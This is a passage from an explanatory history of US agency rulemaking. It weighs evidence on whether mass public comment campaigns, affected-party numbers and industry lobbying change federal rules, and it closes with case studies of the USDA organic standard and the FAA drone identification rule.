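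The additions are the best evidence that the campaign influenced EPA, but the coalition had also asked for them in a detailed legal and technical comment, and nobody can know how EPA would have responded to that comment without the 944,000 letters. There is stronger evidence that the numbers helped EPA defend its rule politically. Most of the letters supported what the agency had already proposed, and McCarthy quoted the percentage to senators while defending the rule. In 2011, an EPA official had similarly told a Republican-led House committee that over 800,000 comments backed a clean air rule. Such support is common. Of the campaigns on EPA proposals from 2007 to 2014 that Potter analysed, 57 per cent asked the agency to finish the rule as proposed and only 8 per cent asked it to drop the rule.

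Political cover can still affect the outcome, because an agency facing hostile legislators might otherwise weaken or abandon a rule. But it helps officials do what they already want, so it would be of little use to a campaign trying to make them withdraw a proposal.

The farm groups lost in 2015, but in 2017 President Trump signed an order to begin repealing the rule and cited opposition from farmers and ranchers. Potter thinks he was perhaps referring to the farm groups' campaigns. About 27,000 people on the losing side had given a new president a justification, much as the 944,000 had given one to EPA.

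### Elected allies and changes of government

If the number of comments matters because of political pressure, campaigns should succeed mainly when they recruit elected allies or coincide with a change of government. A million letters should achieve little if no legislator takes them up and the agency's leaders disagree with them. The same letters could matter a great deal two years later under new leaders, or if Congress cancels the finished rule, as it did with a tax-reporting rule for cryptocurrency brokers in 2025. They could have this effect even if they contain no new information about the subject of the rule.

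The theory also predicts who will campaign. *Formalizing the Theory*, Judge-Lord's mathematical appendix, shows that a group which does better in quiet, technical negotiations should avoid publicity until its opponents have made the rule a public fight. Potter's figures fit this. Of the 57 EPA proposals in her data that drew campaigns, only five drew them from industry but not from advocacy groups.

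It is harder to show that campaigns cause the successes. Legislators may step in because a lobbyist called them, which looks the same in the data as a response to constituents' letters. A new government may repeal a rule it would have disliked anyway. Officials who expect a campaign may soften the draft before they publish it, and comparing the draft with the final rule can't detect this effect of public pressure. Judge-Lord's own statistics give the direct path little support.

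## The view that the number of affected parties decides

The first two views concern what officials do with comments, while a third concerns who has enough at stake to take part. If a rule would cost a few firms a great deal and help each member of the public only a little, the firms will hire experts and meet officials, and most of the public will do nothing. On this view, the imbalance usually settles the outcome before the agency reads or counts any comments.

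### Olson's logic of collective action

The economist Mancur Olson made the underlying argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each member of a group with a common interest has a reason to leave the work to others, because every member enjoys the result whether or not they helped to get it. The group may therefore fail to act on that interest, though people often assume it will. Olson's later summary, *collective action* (2008), gives the example of a farmer who would gain from a tariff on imported crops. If the tariff passes, the farmer gets the higher price even without paying dues to the organisation that lobbied for it, and one farmer's dues are very unlikely to decide whether it passes.

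Suppose a proposed rule would cost five firms $200 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. Each side has $1 billion at stake in total. But acting to influence the rule is worthwhile for a single firm or person only if it changes the probability that the rule passes by at least the cost of acting divided by that party's own stake.

| Action | Cost | Shift needed to repay one firm | Shift needed to repay one member of the public |
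|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short comment | $2 of time | Almost none | 20 percentage points |
| Hire experts to write a report | $500,000 | 0.25 points | No shift is large enough |
| Spend a year meeting officials | $2 million | 1 point | No shift is large enough |

A firm that expects its lawyers to change the odds by as little as two percentage points should pay for both the report and the meetings, whatever the other four do. No single comment will change the odds by 20 points, so a person who cares only about the $10 should not write one.

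The five firms also have good reason to cooperate and share the cost of lobbying, because each gets a fifth of the benefit of its own lobbying and would notice if another stopped contributing. If one firm has much more to lose than the others, it may pay for nearly everything while they benefit for free. Cooperation is harder among 100 million people, because each gets only one hundred-millionth of the benefit and nobody notices who doesn't contribute.

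Large groups can overcome this problem with what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Many US farm organisations deduct dues from the rebates that farmers receive from cooperatives and insurance companies. This helps explain how farmers, who are far too numerous to bargain as a few firms can, could pay for a campaign against the Waters of the United States rule. Consumers and taxpayers rarely have similar incentives.

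Many people join mass comment campaigns out of conviction, and advocacy groups cut the effort to a minute or two by supplying the text. Olson's argument, taken literally, implies that these campaigns should not exist. It is more useful for predicting who will pay for expertise than who will sign a letter, because conviction and a template are more likely to produce form letters than technical evidence such as toxicology reports.

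### Wilson's four types of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a book on nine regulatory programmes. He sorted policies into four types by whether their benefits go to a few people or many, and whether their costs fall on a few or many. Rules discussed earlier in this history roughly illustrate the four types.

| Type | Who benefits | Who pays | A technology rule |
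|---|---|---|---|
| Client politics | A few | Many | Stem cell guidelines, 2009: grants for some laboratories, at taxpayers' expense |
| Entrepreneurial politics | Many | A few | The do-not-call register: fewer unwanted calls, less business for telemarketers |
| Interest-group politics | A few | A few | The rule on utility poles: companies that attach cables against companies that own poles |
| Majoritarian politics | Many | Many | Airbag switches, 1997: motorists faced both the benefits and the risks |

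In client politics, the beneficiaries organise and the people who bear the burden hardly notice it. In interest-group politics, both sides organise and oppose each other. In majoritarian politics, neither side has much reason to organise.

Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest kind for the public to win, since only the opponents have a strong reason to organise. An activist, an official or a politician has to act on behalf of everyone else. Even a victory may not last. *Policy Influence* quotes a warning from Wilson's later work that a movement may lose interest in the agency it created and leave its staff to face a hostile industry alone.

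The stem cell guidelines show a limit of the typology. Based on money alone, they should have drawn little opposition, but about 30,000 people objected for moral reasons. In *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book, DeLong (1982) writes that Wilson himself stressed the influence of ideas and thought a single explanation of regulatory politics was about as useful as a single explanation of disease.

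DeLong also reports the legal scholar Peter Schuck's objection that often nobody knows in advance who will benefit and who will bear the costs. That is especially likely with a new technology. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on political analysis, adds that politics affects who gets the costs and benefits. For example, lobbyists may persuade an agency to move a duty from manufacturers to their customers, so the number of affected parties can be a result of politics as well as an influence on it.

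### Information capture

The duty to answer significant comments protects a lone commenter with a good argument, but it also favours anyone who has the resources to make hundreds of arguments. Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how a party can gain control of a rule through the volume and complexity of its submissions.

Agencies must consider whatever they receive, without the limits on length and type size that appeal courts set for lawyers' briefs. A firm with a lot at stake can send technical studies, follow-up memoranda and petitions for years, and it might later raise each new point in court. Consumer and environmental groups have to read all this material to keep up. As the dispute becomes more technical, they also find it harder to explain to donors why it matters, and many drop out. Officials then hear mainly from the side most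 likely to sue, and they give way on at least some points.

Engstrom (2013) distinguishes two older ideas of capture: some interests win systematically because they organise more easily, or an industry persuades regulators to think as it does. Information capture builds on the first, but Wagner argues that it can happen even when officials are determined to resist and firms are not trying to overwhelm anyone. Poorly funded groups can still win if the issue is prominent and they care enough about it. Comments may also be only a small part of the process. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found little support for the idea that comments alone produce information capture in AI policy.

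The best evidence comes from *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), which followed 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from before the proposal until after the final version. Before publishing a proposal, EPA had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry then sent 81 per cent of the comments and public interest groups 4 per cent. Industry commented on all of the rules, and public interest groups on fewer than half.

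Eighty-three per cent of the significant changes EPA made after the comment period weakened the rule. EPA made more such changes when industry sent more comments. The volume of comments may have led to the changes, or firms may comment more on rules that have more problems. The measurements are also rough, because the law students who classified the changes often disagreed and could not reliably tell major changes from minor ones.

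### Why few firms make the docket matter less

When a rule binds only five firms, an official can talk to all of them in a week. The firms usually know best what compliance would cost, so the agency needs their information. They are also the most likely to sue, so an agreement with them removes much of the legal risk. The main decisions may therefore be made before the docket opens, and officials then have reason to resist any comment that would upset the agreement, however many people submit it.

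Industry lawyers understand this and advise clients to get involved before the agency proposes a rule. One corporate official, whom Wagner, Barnes and Peters quote from earlier interviews, spent about nine months preparing a 300-page draft regulation and supporting explanation before EPA had started work. The official thought it had "a tremendous impact".

EPA's rules requiring manufacturers to test chemicals are close to a pure case of rules that affect few parties. In *Deliberative Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) studied all 38 such rules issued between 1984 and 1993. Most placed duties on only a few industries, and 87 per cent of EPA's recorded contacts with outsiders took place outside the comment period. In the three rules they examined closely, EPA either relied on industry to formulate the proposal or negotiated its content before publishing it. No public interest group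 took part at any stage in 31 of the 38 rules.

Nearly all the comments came from industry, yet EPA rejected 56 per cent of the suggestions in them and clearly accepted only 24 per cent. Wagner and colleagues could not tell whether officials treated the proposal as a deal they had already made or judged the comments on their merits and found them weak. When EPA changed a proposal in a direction they could identify, it weakened the testing requirements 91 per cent of the time. A small number of affected firms therefore predicts where officials will settle a rule better than it predicts who will win.

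Workplace safety rules are a useful comparison because unions can speak for workers and associations can speak for employers. In the 39 Occupational Safety and Health Administration rules that Wagner and colleagues studied, 68 per cent of recorded participation took place in the public comment and hearing stage, compared with about 16 per cent for the chemical tests. A private deal is harder to reach when both sides are organised, as Wilson's typology would suggest. But the safety agency also routinely holds public hearings, which accounts for some of the difference.

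Private dealings can also reopen a finished rule. The coke-oven standards that EPA eased in 2025 applied to a handful of companies. SEJ's *Records Show Industry Sway On Toxic Emissions Rollback* describes how EPA accepted the manufacturers' help in easing the rule while the public had no part. When only one company is affected, officials can issue an order instead of a rule, as they did against the AI model Claude Fable 5.

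### Users and other indirectly affected parties

A rule directly affects the parties that must comply with it. It indirectly affects those that have no duty under it but feel its effects, such as a higher price or the loss of a product. A rule that binds five firms can indirectly affect 100 million others.

Lawmakers worried about the same AI technology can choose a rule that directly affects a handful of parties or one that directly affects thousands, depending on who must comply. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of US companies building the most capable AI systems at five to ten. Rules on AI models place the duty on those developers and leave users freer. Rules on particular uses, such as a business using AI to make decisions about people, can place it on thousands of organisations, though developers still suffer indirectly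 if the cost of complying discourages customers.

The main counterargument is that indirectly affected people sometimes organise too. Even if the average loss is $10, a minority may lose far more. Suppose 500,000 people who depended on a product bore the whole $1 billion loss, or $2,000 each. If only a tenth of them gave $20 to a campaign, it would have $1 million, enough for two of the expert reports in the earlier example. The firms could contact their customers, which would solve much of the problem of finding and organising them. Firms have most reason to do this after private talks have failed, because before then publicity would put a favourable deal at risk.

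*Assessing the Lay of the Land* points out that politicians sometimes protect an unorganised public if they expect it to become angry and vote accordingly. This depends on voters connecting the harm with the politicians' decision. They can do so more easily when a rule requires them to register something they own than when it makes a company raise its prices, because customers may blame the company. People who would suffer only in the future, such as the victims of a later accident, cannot organise at all because they do not yet know that they will be harmed.

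### When mass comments should work

If the number of affected parties decides whether mass comments change a rule, they are likely to succeed mainly when ordinary people or many small firms must comply themselves. Officials cannot meet them all privately, so comments become an important way to learn what compliance would involve. The commenters also have a clear personal stake, and if enough of them refuse to comply, the agency will struggle to enforce the rule. Mass comments are unlikely to succeed when only a few large firms must comply, unless those firms want the same outcome as the commenters or users have unusually strong reasons to organise.

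The other two views often lead to the same prediction as this one. Thousands of small businesses can supply facts that officials lack, and they have representatives in Congress, so a victory for them would not show which mechanism produced it. Rules that bind a few large firms but draw a huge public response are more revealing. If public comments regularly change those rules against the firms' wishes, the number of directly affected parties matters less than Olson's logic suggests.

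## Do larger campaigns win more often?

None of the main statistical studies has found a reliable link between the size of a comment campaign and what the agency does. The studies find that agencies answer most campaigns and that some kinds of commenters do better than others. But groups choose which rules to campaign on, so the lack of a link is weaker evidence against campaigns than it seems.

Earlier research was more encouraging about comments in general. *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* reported in 2015 that studies consistently found that comments affect rules. Most of that research left out mass campaigns. According to Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, nearly all empirical studies of rulemaking discard unsophisticated comments from ordinary people, and only two earlier published studies had compared campaigns with outcomes. These were Shapiro's study of nine rules and a study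 of the EPA.

### What EPA acknowledged and what it changed

EPA is the only agency that regularly labels mass campaigns in its dockets, which makes them easier to study there. Balla and colleagues studied the 22 OIRA-reviewed EPA rules that drew at least one campaign and were proposed in 2012 or later and finished before President Obama left office. Of the 1,049 campaigns on these rules, 363 concerned the Clean Power Plan, which limited carbon emissions from power stations. For comparison, they sampled up to 20 comments per rule from companies and other organisations, 417 in total.

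In its response documents, which can run to thousands of pages, EPA mentioned 81 per cent of the campaigns and 79 per cent of the organisations' comments at least once. However, it mentioned the average organisation's comment 14 times and the average campaign three times. It mentioned one electricity company's comment on wastewater from power plants 154 times.

Balla and colleagues checked whether each final EPA rule was stricter or looser than the proposal on five points: how many firms or facilities it covered, how many activities or substances it covered, how tight the limits were, the deadlines, and the monitoring and reporting duties. For each comment, they calculated the share of these points on which the outcome matched the request. That share averaged 0.42 for organisations' comments and 0.26 for campaigns.

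Larger campaigns did not win more often. The correlation between the number of letters in a campaign and how closely the outcome matched its request was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of letters was just as weakly correlated with the number of mentions. Half of the campaigns had 285 letters or fewer, but a few very large ones raised the average to 8,083.

The gap between organisations' comments (0.42) and campaigns (0.26) was no longer statistically significant once Balla and colleagues took account of which side a comment came from, so it is weak evidence that agencies respond to reasons. Regulated industries wrote 81 per cent of the organisations' comments, while environmental groups and others who wanted strict rules ran 68 per cent of the campaigns. Campaigns by regulated industries scored 0.39 and campaigns by the other side scored 0.16, even though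 the president was sympathetic to environmental groups. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that campaigns work by appealing to friendly politicians, and fits better with the view that the firms with most at stake usually do best.

The scoring can understate a campaign's success, though. If a campaign used a form letter to ask for a stronger rule and EPA issued the rule exactly as proposed, the campaign scored zero, even if its members greatly preferred that rule to none. The study also counts each allied group's defeat separately, so Judge-Lord prefers to score coalitions.

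### Coalitions with and without a campaign

Judge-Lord studied 31 randomly chosen rules that had drawn a campaign and 45 rules without one on which the same organisations had commented. The rules came from 36 agencies. Research assistants read 6,171 documents and scored each organisation's success from -2, if the rule moved decidedly in the opposite direction to its request, to 2, if the agency did most of what it asked. This produced scores for 256 coalitions, 102 of which were single organisations.

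The table gives the main estimates, which cover 228 coalitions and account for differences between agencies and presidents. Businesses lead most private-interest coalitions, while non-profit groups and governments lead most public-interest ones. The standard error measures uncertainty, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Characteristic of the coalition | Difference in score | Standard error |
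|---|---|---|
| Private-interest coalition that ran a campaign, compared with one that did not | +0.45 | 0.34 |
| Extra effect of a campaign if the coalition was public-interest | -1.49 | 0.51 |
| Supported the draft rule | +1.51 | 0.33 |
| Had ten times as many member organisations | +0.65 | 0.26 |

A private-interest coalition with a campaign did slightly better than one without, but the difference could be due to chance. A public-interest coalition with a campaign scored about one point lower than a similar coalition without one (the sum of the first two rows).

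The evidence that campaigns work is no stronger when the analysis counts form letters instead of only recording whether a campaign took place. Public-interest coalitions with ten times as many letters scored about a third of a point lower. In another version of the analysis, scores fell as campaigns grew and recovered only as campaigns approached a million comments. Judge-Lord suggests that officials may learn something new about public demand only from a very large campaign. But few campaigns are that large, so the recovery depends on a handful of rules.

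Supporting the draft rule was the best predictor of success. Part of this advantage is automatic, because agencies often finalize a rule unchanged, and a coalition that wanted no changes then gets what it asked for. Supporters also tend to share the agency's aims, so officials are more likely to accept their suggestions.

Coalitions with more organisations also won more often, but those with more people sending letters did not. Officials may see a long list of organisations as a sign of broad agreement, or large coalitions may form around popular requests. The link between the number of organisations and success disappeared when Judge-Lord compared each organisation's results across different rules, so adding more organisations to a letter may not help.

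### Support from members of Congress

If campaigns work through political pressure, they should attract legislators, and coalitions with more legislators should do better. Some evidence supports the first prediction, since rules with more mass comments also drew more comments from members of Congress. In Judge-Lord's estimates, private-interest coalitions with campaigns had roughly twice as many supportive legislators as those without, while public-interest coalitions with campaigns had only about a fifth more. But something other than the campaigns may have prompted the legislators to write.

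The evidence for the second step is weaker. Each additional supportive legislator raised a coalition's score by 0.008 points, with a standard error of 0.023. Even 18 legislators, the most in any coalition, would add about 0.14 points on a scale from -2 to 2. Once the analysis accounts for a coalition's size and whether it supported the draft, the estimates do not show that coalitions with more legislators win more often. Judge-Lord still argues in the chapter *Conclusion* that they do, and that campaigns are most likely to work through Congress.

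*Why Comment* (Kinnard, 2026) found a similar limit to the power of Congress. It examined comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, between 2010 and 2022. The SEC was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to other legislators, but it was more responsive to better comments. The study measured responsiveness by how often the SEC cited a legislator's comment, not by whether the comment changed the rule. Neither study covers private phone calls or threats to an agency's budget, which a powerful legislator may prefer to writing a comment.

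### Why a campaign can appear to backfire

In Judge-Lord's data, organisations whose comments had a campaign behind them scored -0.75 on average, compared with zero for all organisations. This is probably because groups often campaign on rules where they already expect to lose, rather than because asking the public for help makes an agency less willing to listen.

Suppose an advocacy group comments on 200 rules. Without a campaign, it would win 70 per cent of the time on the 100 rules where the agency is friendly and 20 per cent of the time on the 100 where the agency is hostile. A campaign adds 10 percentage points to its chances in either case.

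If the group focuses on hostile rules, it might campaign on 80 of them and on 20 of the friendly ones. It then wins 24 of the hostile rules and 16 of the friendly ones, or 40 of its 100 campaigns. It also wins 60 of the 100 rules where it does not campaign. A researcher comparing the two figures would conclude that campaigns reduce the chance of winning by 20 points, when they increase it by 10 points.

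Choosing mostly friendly rules creates the opposite error. If a group ran 80 campaigns on friendly rules so that it could claim credit for the victories, the campaigns would appear to work even if they had no effect.

| Where the group campaigns | Wins with a campaign | Wins without a campaign | Apparent effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly where it expects to lose | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | -20 points | +10 points |
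| Mostly where it expects to win | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | +30 points | None |

Comparing hostile rules only with other hostile rules would give the right answer in both cases, but researchers cannot directly observe how hostile an agency is. Judge-Lord controlled for some signs of hostility, such as whether the coalition supported the draft, and also compared the same organisation's results on rules with and without a campaign behind it. This second comparison removes permanent differences between organisations, such as the quality of their lawyers, but not the problem in the example, where a single group chooses which rules to campaign on.

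In that comparison, campaigns made almost no difference for private interests, while public-interest groups again did much worse with a campaign. Most of their losses came under President Trump. This matches the first row of the table, because the Sierra Club and similar groups had reasons, such as recruiting members, to campaign against that administration even when they expected to lose. Judge-Lord argues that businesses have fewer such reasons and campaign mainly when they think it will work. If so, the estimate for public-interest campaigns is too low, and the small advantage for private-interest campaigns may be overstated.

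Judge-Lord acknowledges that the study may also miss early concessions in the draft rule and victories achieved through delay, and that the sample is small. Only 46 coalitions ran campaigns, and 11 of those represented private interests. For those 11, the estimates are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to an improvement of more than one point.

A better test would need something that changed the number of comments for reasons unrelated to any particular rule. The closure of the regulations.gov interface in August 2025 comes close, because it made bulk commenting harder on every docket at once. Researchers could compare rules from before and after the closure, although the second Trump administration was less than seven months old at the time.

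### Replies that lead to no change

EPA mentions most campaigns, but that is little evidence that they influence its rules. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Tran and colleagues report that about two thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Even the other third is weak evidence of influence, since an agency can cite a helpful comment to justify a change it had already decided to make.

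Other measures of how often commenters get what they want give roughly similar results. *DOCKET* (2026), a paper on AI tools for commenters, paired 1,000 comments with provisions that agencies had changed or added after the proposal. An AI model classified 13.8 per cent of the comments as having their wording adopted in the final rule, 15.8 per cent as having their concern addressed in the agency's own words, 35.4 per cent as rejected, and the rest as showing no sign of influence. A human check confirmed 80 per cent of the cases of adopted wording. Because the sample left out provisions that stayed the same, it cannot show how often comments succeed overall.

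*When Will They Listen*, a Mercatus Center study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the policy succeeded much less often. Agencies wrote their most detailed replies to objections about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response. If legal objections lead agencies to defend a rule more thoroughly rather than change it, the duty to answer comments gives commenters less power than many lawyers think.

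Unlike these three studies, *Who Gets Heeded* (Fan and Yao, 2026) tests whether more comments on the same point make a change more likely. Fan and Yao used AI to extract 12,243 individual proposed obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, from 29 EPA rulemakings and match them with the comments that discussed them. EPA revised 69.0 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters had discussed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the rest.

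That gap could mean that comments lead to revisions, or that controversial rules attract more comments and also change more throughout, including in parts nobody mentioned. To separate these explanations, Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed ones, but the margin of error ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the true effect could be a slight decrease, no change or a large increase.

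Form letters did not explain the overall gap. About a third of the comments that addressed an obligation were nearly identical to others, but counting each group of copies as one comment widened the gap slightly, to 21 points. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference. EPA revised 62.3 per cent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 per cent of those that at least one supported. This comparison is rough because some obligations had both supporters and opponents, but it gives no sign that officials were tallying comments for and against.

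Commenters addressed only 5.6 per cent of the obligations, and fewer than 2 per cent of the revised obligations were heavily discussed. Commenters had addressed only three of the 210 obligations that EPA dropped entirely. Most revisions probably had causes outside the docket, but the method would miss any influence that a letter about a rule in general had on a provision it never mentioned.

Fan and Yao's definition of a revision includes changes of wording that don't affect what anyone must do. Their software was bad at separating these from real changes. Among 116 heavily discussed obligations, it classed 58 changes as editorial, but human readers agreed that only 15 were.

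### Does it matter who sends the comment?

The Yackees' 2006 study of 40 rules found that businesses have more influence than other commenters. Judge-Lord found no such advantage. Coalitions led by businesses scored slightly lower than others, though the difference could be due to chance. The results may differ because Judge-Lord's sample contained many more controversial rules. Businesses may have an advantage mainly on rules that few other people notice. If so, publicity would help their opponents even if the number of letters did not.

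The best recent evidence for business influence, however, comes from rules that other people certainly noticed. In *Comments that Count*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 25 SEC rules on corporate governance, such as rules on executive pay and shareholder votes. They collected 6,621 letters and identified 49 important changes between the proposals and the final rules. When the SEC explains a change, it cites letters on both sides in its footnotes. For each change, they gave a cited letter one point if the SEC moved in its direction and took away a point if the SEC moved the other way.

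Letters from listed companies scored 0.35 points higher than letters from academics on the same rule, a large difference given that most letters scored zero. The difference remained when Du and colleagues controlled for the letters' length and sophistication. Better letters got better results, but most of this advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for who sent them. Du and colleagues suggest that the SEC may pay more attention to companies because they can afford to sue.

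Du and colleagues left more than 400,000 form letters out of the main analysis. About 98 per cent of them supported shareholders' rights over managers' freedom, and the SEC was less likely to cite them than individually written letters. Of the 49 important changes, 28 favoured managers and 13 favoured shareholders. The form letters clearly did not win their side most of these changes, but without knowing which rules they were about, it is impossible to tell whether they prevented worse results for shareholders.

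When the final rules came out, companies whose letters the SEC had cited for a pro-management change lost about 0.7 per cent of their value over three days. Du and colleagues therefore doubt that the SEC had planned to retreat all along and used the letters as an excuse. Investors would have expected such a retreat, so share prices should not have moved much. They do not claim that the letters themselves caused the changes, and the letters may have mattered less than meetings the same companies had in private.

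In Fan and Yao's EPA data, however, changes to an obligation were more likely to be merely editorial when organisations made up most of its commenters. But Fan and Yao had to guess from each comment's title whether an organisation or an individual had sent it. With a stricter method, too few obligations had mostly organisational commenters for a useful comparison.

Businesses may also gain from being able to afford very large submissions. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information, while well-funded groups sent enormous submissions that seemed designed to prepare for a lawsuit. This resembles what Wagner calls information capture.

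### From environmental rules to new technologies

Most of this evidence comes from environmental policy. Two of the main studies cover only EPA, and at least 17 of the 76 rules in Judge-Lord's data came from agencies for fisheries, wildlife and offshore drilling. Those data come from regulations.gov, so they leave out the Federal Communications Commission, which takes comments through its own system and has made some of the best-known technology rules. Wagner and colleagues, who studied that commission as well as EPA, found substantial variation between agencies.

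Mass comments are probably less effective on pollution rules than on other rules. EPA has its own scientists and decades of experience with most of the industries it regulates, so it is unlikely to learn anything new from a public comment. An agency dealing with a new product may know much less about how people use it. Also, most campaigns in Balla and colleagues' study came from groups that wanted other people to face stricter rules, whereas the people commenting on a new technology may be the ones who must comply. If the number of directly affected parties matters most, their comments should count for more, but the EPA studies can barely test this.

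The results may not even apply to EPA today. Fan and Yao found that among rules proposed in 2010-2012, heavily discussed obligations were 35 percentage points more likely to change than others. The gap shrank in each later period and reversed for rules proposed in 2019-2022. Each later period had only four or five rulemakings, so the decline may be due to chance, but an average over all the years is a poor guide to current practice.

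The finding that extra copies of the same letter add little is the most likely to apply to other agencies, because every agency that follows the ordinary procedure has the same duty to answer arguments rather than count comments. Studies with very different methods also support it. The exact size of any advantage for businesses or expert comments is much less likely to be the same at another agency.

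A more basic gap in all these studies is that they include only rules that an agency finished. Judge-Lord acknowledges that this leaves out some victories by organisations that wanted a proposal dropped. Evidence on withdrawals therefore has to come from individual cases.

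## Food, drone and cryptocurrency rules that drew thousands of comments

Four US rules on new technologies each drew thousands of comments, and each time the opponents won at least part of what they wanted. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) barred genetic engineering from organic food. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped one of the two tracking systems it had planned for drones. The Treasury Department withdrew a rule on private cryptocurrency wallets, and Congress cancelled a tax rule for cryptocurrency brokers. People remember these cases partly because the opponents did well, so the cases cannot show how often campaigns succeed. They are more useful for working out why, because the agencies usually published their reasons and the dates rule out some explanations.

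### Organic food standards, 1997-2000

In the 1990s, 49 state and private organisations each had their own standards for organic food. An organic trade association asked Congress to step in, and the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990 required USDA to write a single national standard. USDA published its proposal on 16 December 1997. The draft did not rule out genetic engineering, irradiation (using radiation to kill germs in food) or sewage sludge as fertiliser, which angered the organic industry. High Country News' *What's in your organic burrito?* describes the draft as allowing genetically engineered ingredients and sludge.

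The standard would apply to farmers and processors who sold food as organic. Nearly all of them would have to pay for certification, which had been optional. Biotechnology companies would have no duties under the standard, but it would determine whether organic farmers could use the companies' seeds.

USDA's *National Organic Program* (2000), the notice that replaced the first draft, reports that 275,603 people commented on that draft, a record for the department. Only one other government proposal, a tobacco rule with 750,000 comments, had drawn more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *USDA Organic Rules May Be Slow in Coming*. In October 1998, USDA asked narrower questions about livestock and certification and received comments from another 10,817 people.

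The new proposal, published on 13 March 2000, barred all three practices. USDA wrote that commenters had almost universally opposed each one, and that it was acting on "this overwhelming public opposition" although no scientific evidence showed an unacceptable risk. It thought genetic engineering and irradiation might even have benefits. The bans also covered non-organic ingredients in any product that was more than half organic. USDA accepted that processors would find it harder to buy ingredients made without genetic engineering, but decided consumers' expectations mattered more. The final standard of December 2000 kept the bans, according to a summary by USAID, the US foreign aid agency.

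Agencies rarely admit so openly that numbers influenced them, and the food industry objected to that influence. In California Healthline's *Organic Foods*, Kelly Johnston of the National Food Processors Association argued that opinion polling cannot determine what is sound science. USDA was writing a marketing standard, meant to ensure that "organic" on a label matches what buyers think it means, and his objection would be stronger against a safety rule. Buyers' expectations are a matter of fact, and their letters are evidence of them. The view that agencies respond to reasons can therefore partly explain this case. But USDA treated the size and near-unanimity of the response as enough, although people who write to an agency are not typical shoppers and a survey would have measured expectations better.

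The main rival explanation is that USDA was following expert advice. The 1990 law set up the National Organic Standards Board, with seats for farmers, processors, environmentalists, consumers and others, to advise on the programme. Most commenters urged USDA to rewrite the draft to follow the board's advice, and USDA did so. Consumers Union's *Comments on the USDA proposed rule on the National Organic Program* (2000) praised the new version for adopting the board's guidance. However, the board's advice had not been enough to sway USDA the first time, since the first board took office in 1993 and the 1997 draft still approved some substances that the board had not recommended.

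The timing also suggests political pressure. By May 1998 the agriculture secretary, Dan Glickman, was telling the Los Angeles Times that USDA would not allow the three practices. Staff had probably not finished analysing the comments by then, because many had arrived at the last minute, but a political appointee could see what the public wanted without it.

Of the four cases, this one is the best evidence that a large number of comments can change a rule. It fits Mendelson's version of that view, because the law left open a choice about values and commenters overwhelmingly agreed on the answer. But the concession was also fairly easy to make, since much of the industry that would have to comply wanted the bans, and companies that used the three practices could still sell their products without an organic label.

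### Drone identification, 2019-2021

On 31 December 2019 the FAA proposed that drones identify themselves in flight. The FAA's *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2020) compares this to a digital licence plate. Most new drones would have had to broadcast their identity and position by radio to anyone nearby while also sending the data over the internet to a private company, which would keep it for six months. A "limited" type of drone would use only the internet. Drones without identification equipment could fly only at approved sites.

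Manufacturers and anyone flying a drone that had to be registered would have to comply. For most owners, that meant a drone weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams). Hundreds of thousands of people flew drones, many as a hobby. This is roughly majoritarian politics in Wilson's typology, so there should have been little organised opposition.

The FAA received about 53,000 comments, according to its final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). Many came from recreational flyers, whose most common objection was that the cost and inconvenience would damage or end their hobby. Form letters played a visible but small part. The FAA mentions one from the First Person View Freedom Coalition, a drone-racing group, and 90 of its members, and another from 33 people who called themselves traditional hobbyists.

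Other comments identified practical problems with the internet requirement:

- Many rural areas have no reliable mobile signal, although they are often the safest places to fly.
- An attack on the companies collecting the data could ground hundreds or thousands of drones, including those of the emergency services.
- Some operators who inspect critical infrastructure work under security rules that forbid an internet connection during flight.
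- The European Union required radio broadcasts but made internet transmission optional, so drones built for Europe might not comply.

The FAA dropped the internet requirement, citing public opposition and technical challenges, and admitted that it "had not foreseen or accounted for many of these challenges". This also ended the limited type of drone, which could identify itself only over the internet. Instead, the FAA let owners attach a small broadcasting module to an existing or home-built drone and fly it outside the approved sites. It also dropped a plan to make hobbyists register each aircraft separately, and stopped requiring home builders to make at least half of a drone themselves. The FAA's estimate of the net cost over ten years fell from about $582 million to $227 million.

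But the FAA kept the central requirement that registered drones broadcast their identity, position, height and speed, along with the location of the operator or the take-off point. It refused general exceptions for recreational flying, farm work and remote areas. Several groups had suggested that pilots declare their flights in advance through an app, but the FAA rejected this too, partly because the information would not be available in places without internet access. Manufacturers had until September 2022 to comply and operators until September 2023.

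The final rule subjected some commenters who disliked surveillance to more of it in one respect. Under the proposal, a limited drone would have sent its data only to a company, but the final rule requires its owner to broadcast the data to everyone nearby. *FAA Announces Final Rule for Remote Drone ID* (2021), from the privacy group EPIC, noted the change. EPIC had asked for public access to the data so that people on the ground would know who was flying above them.

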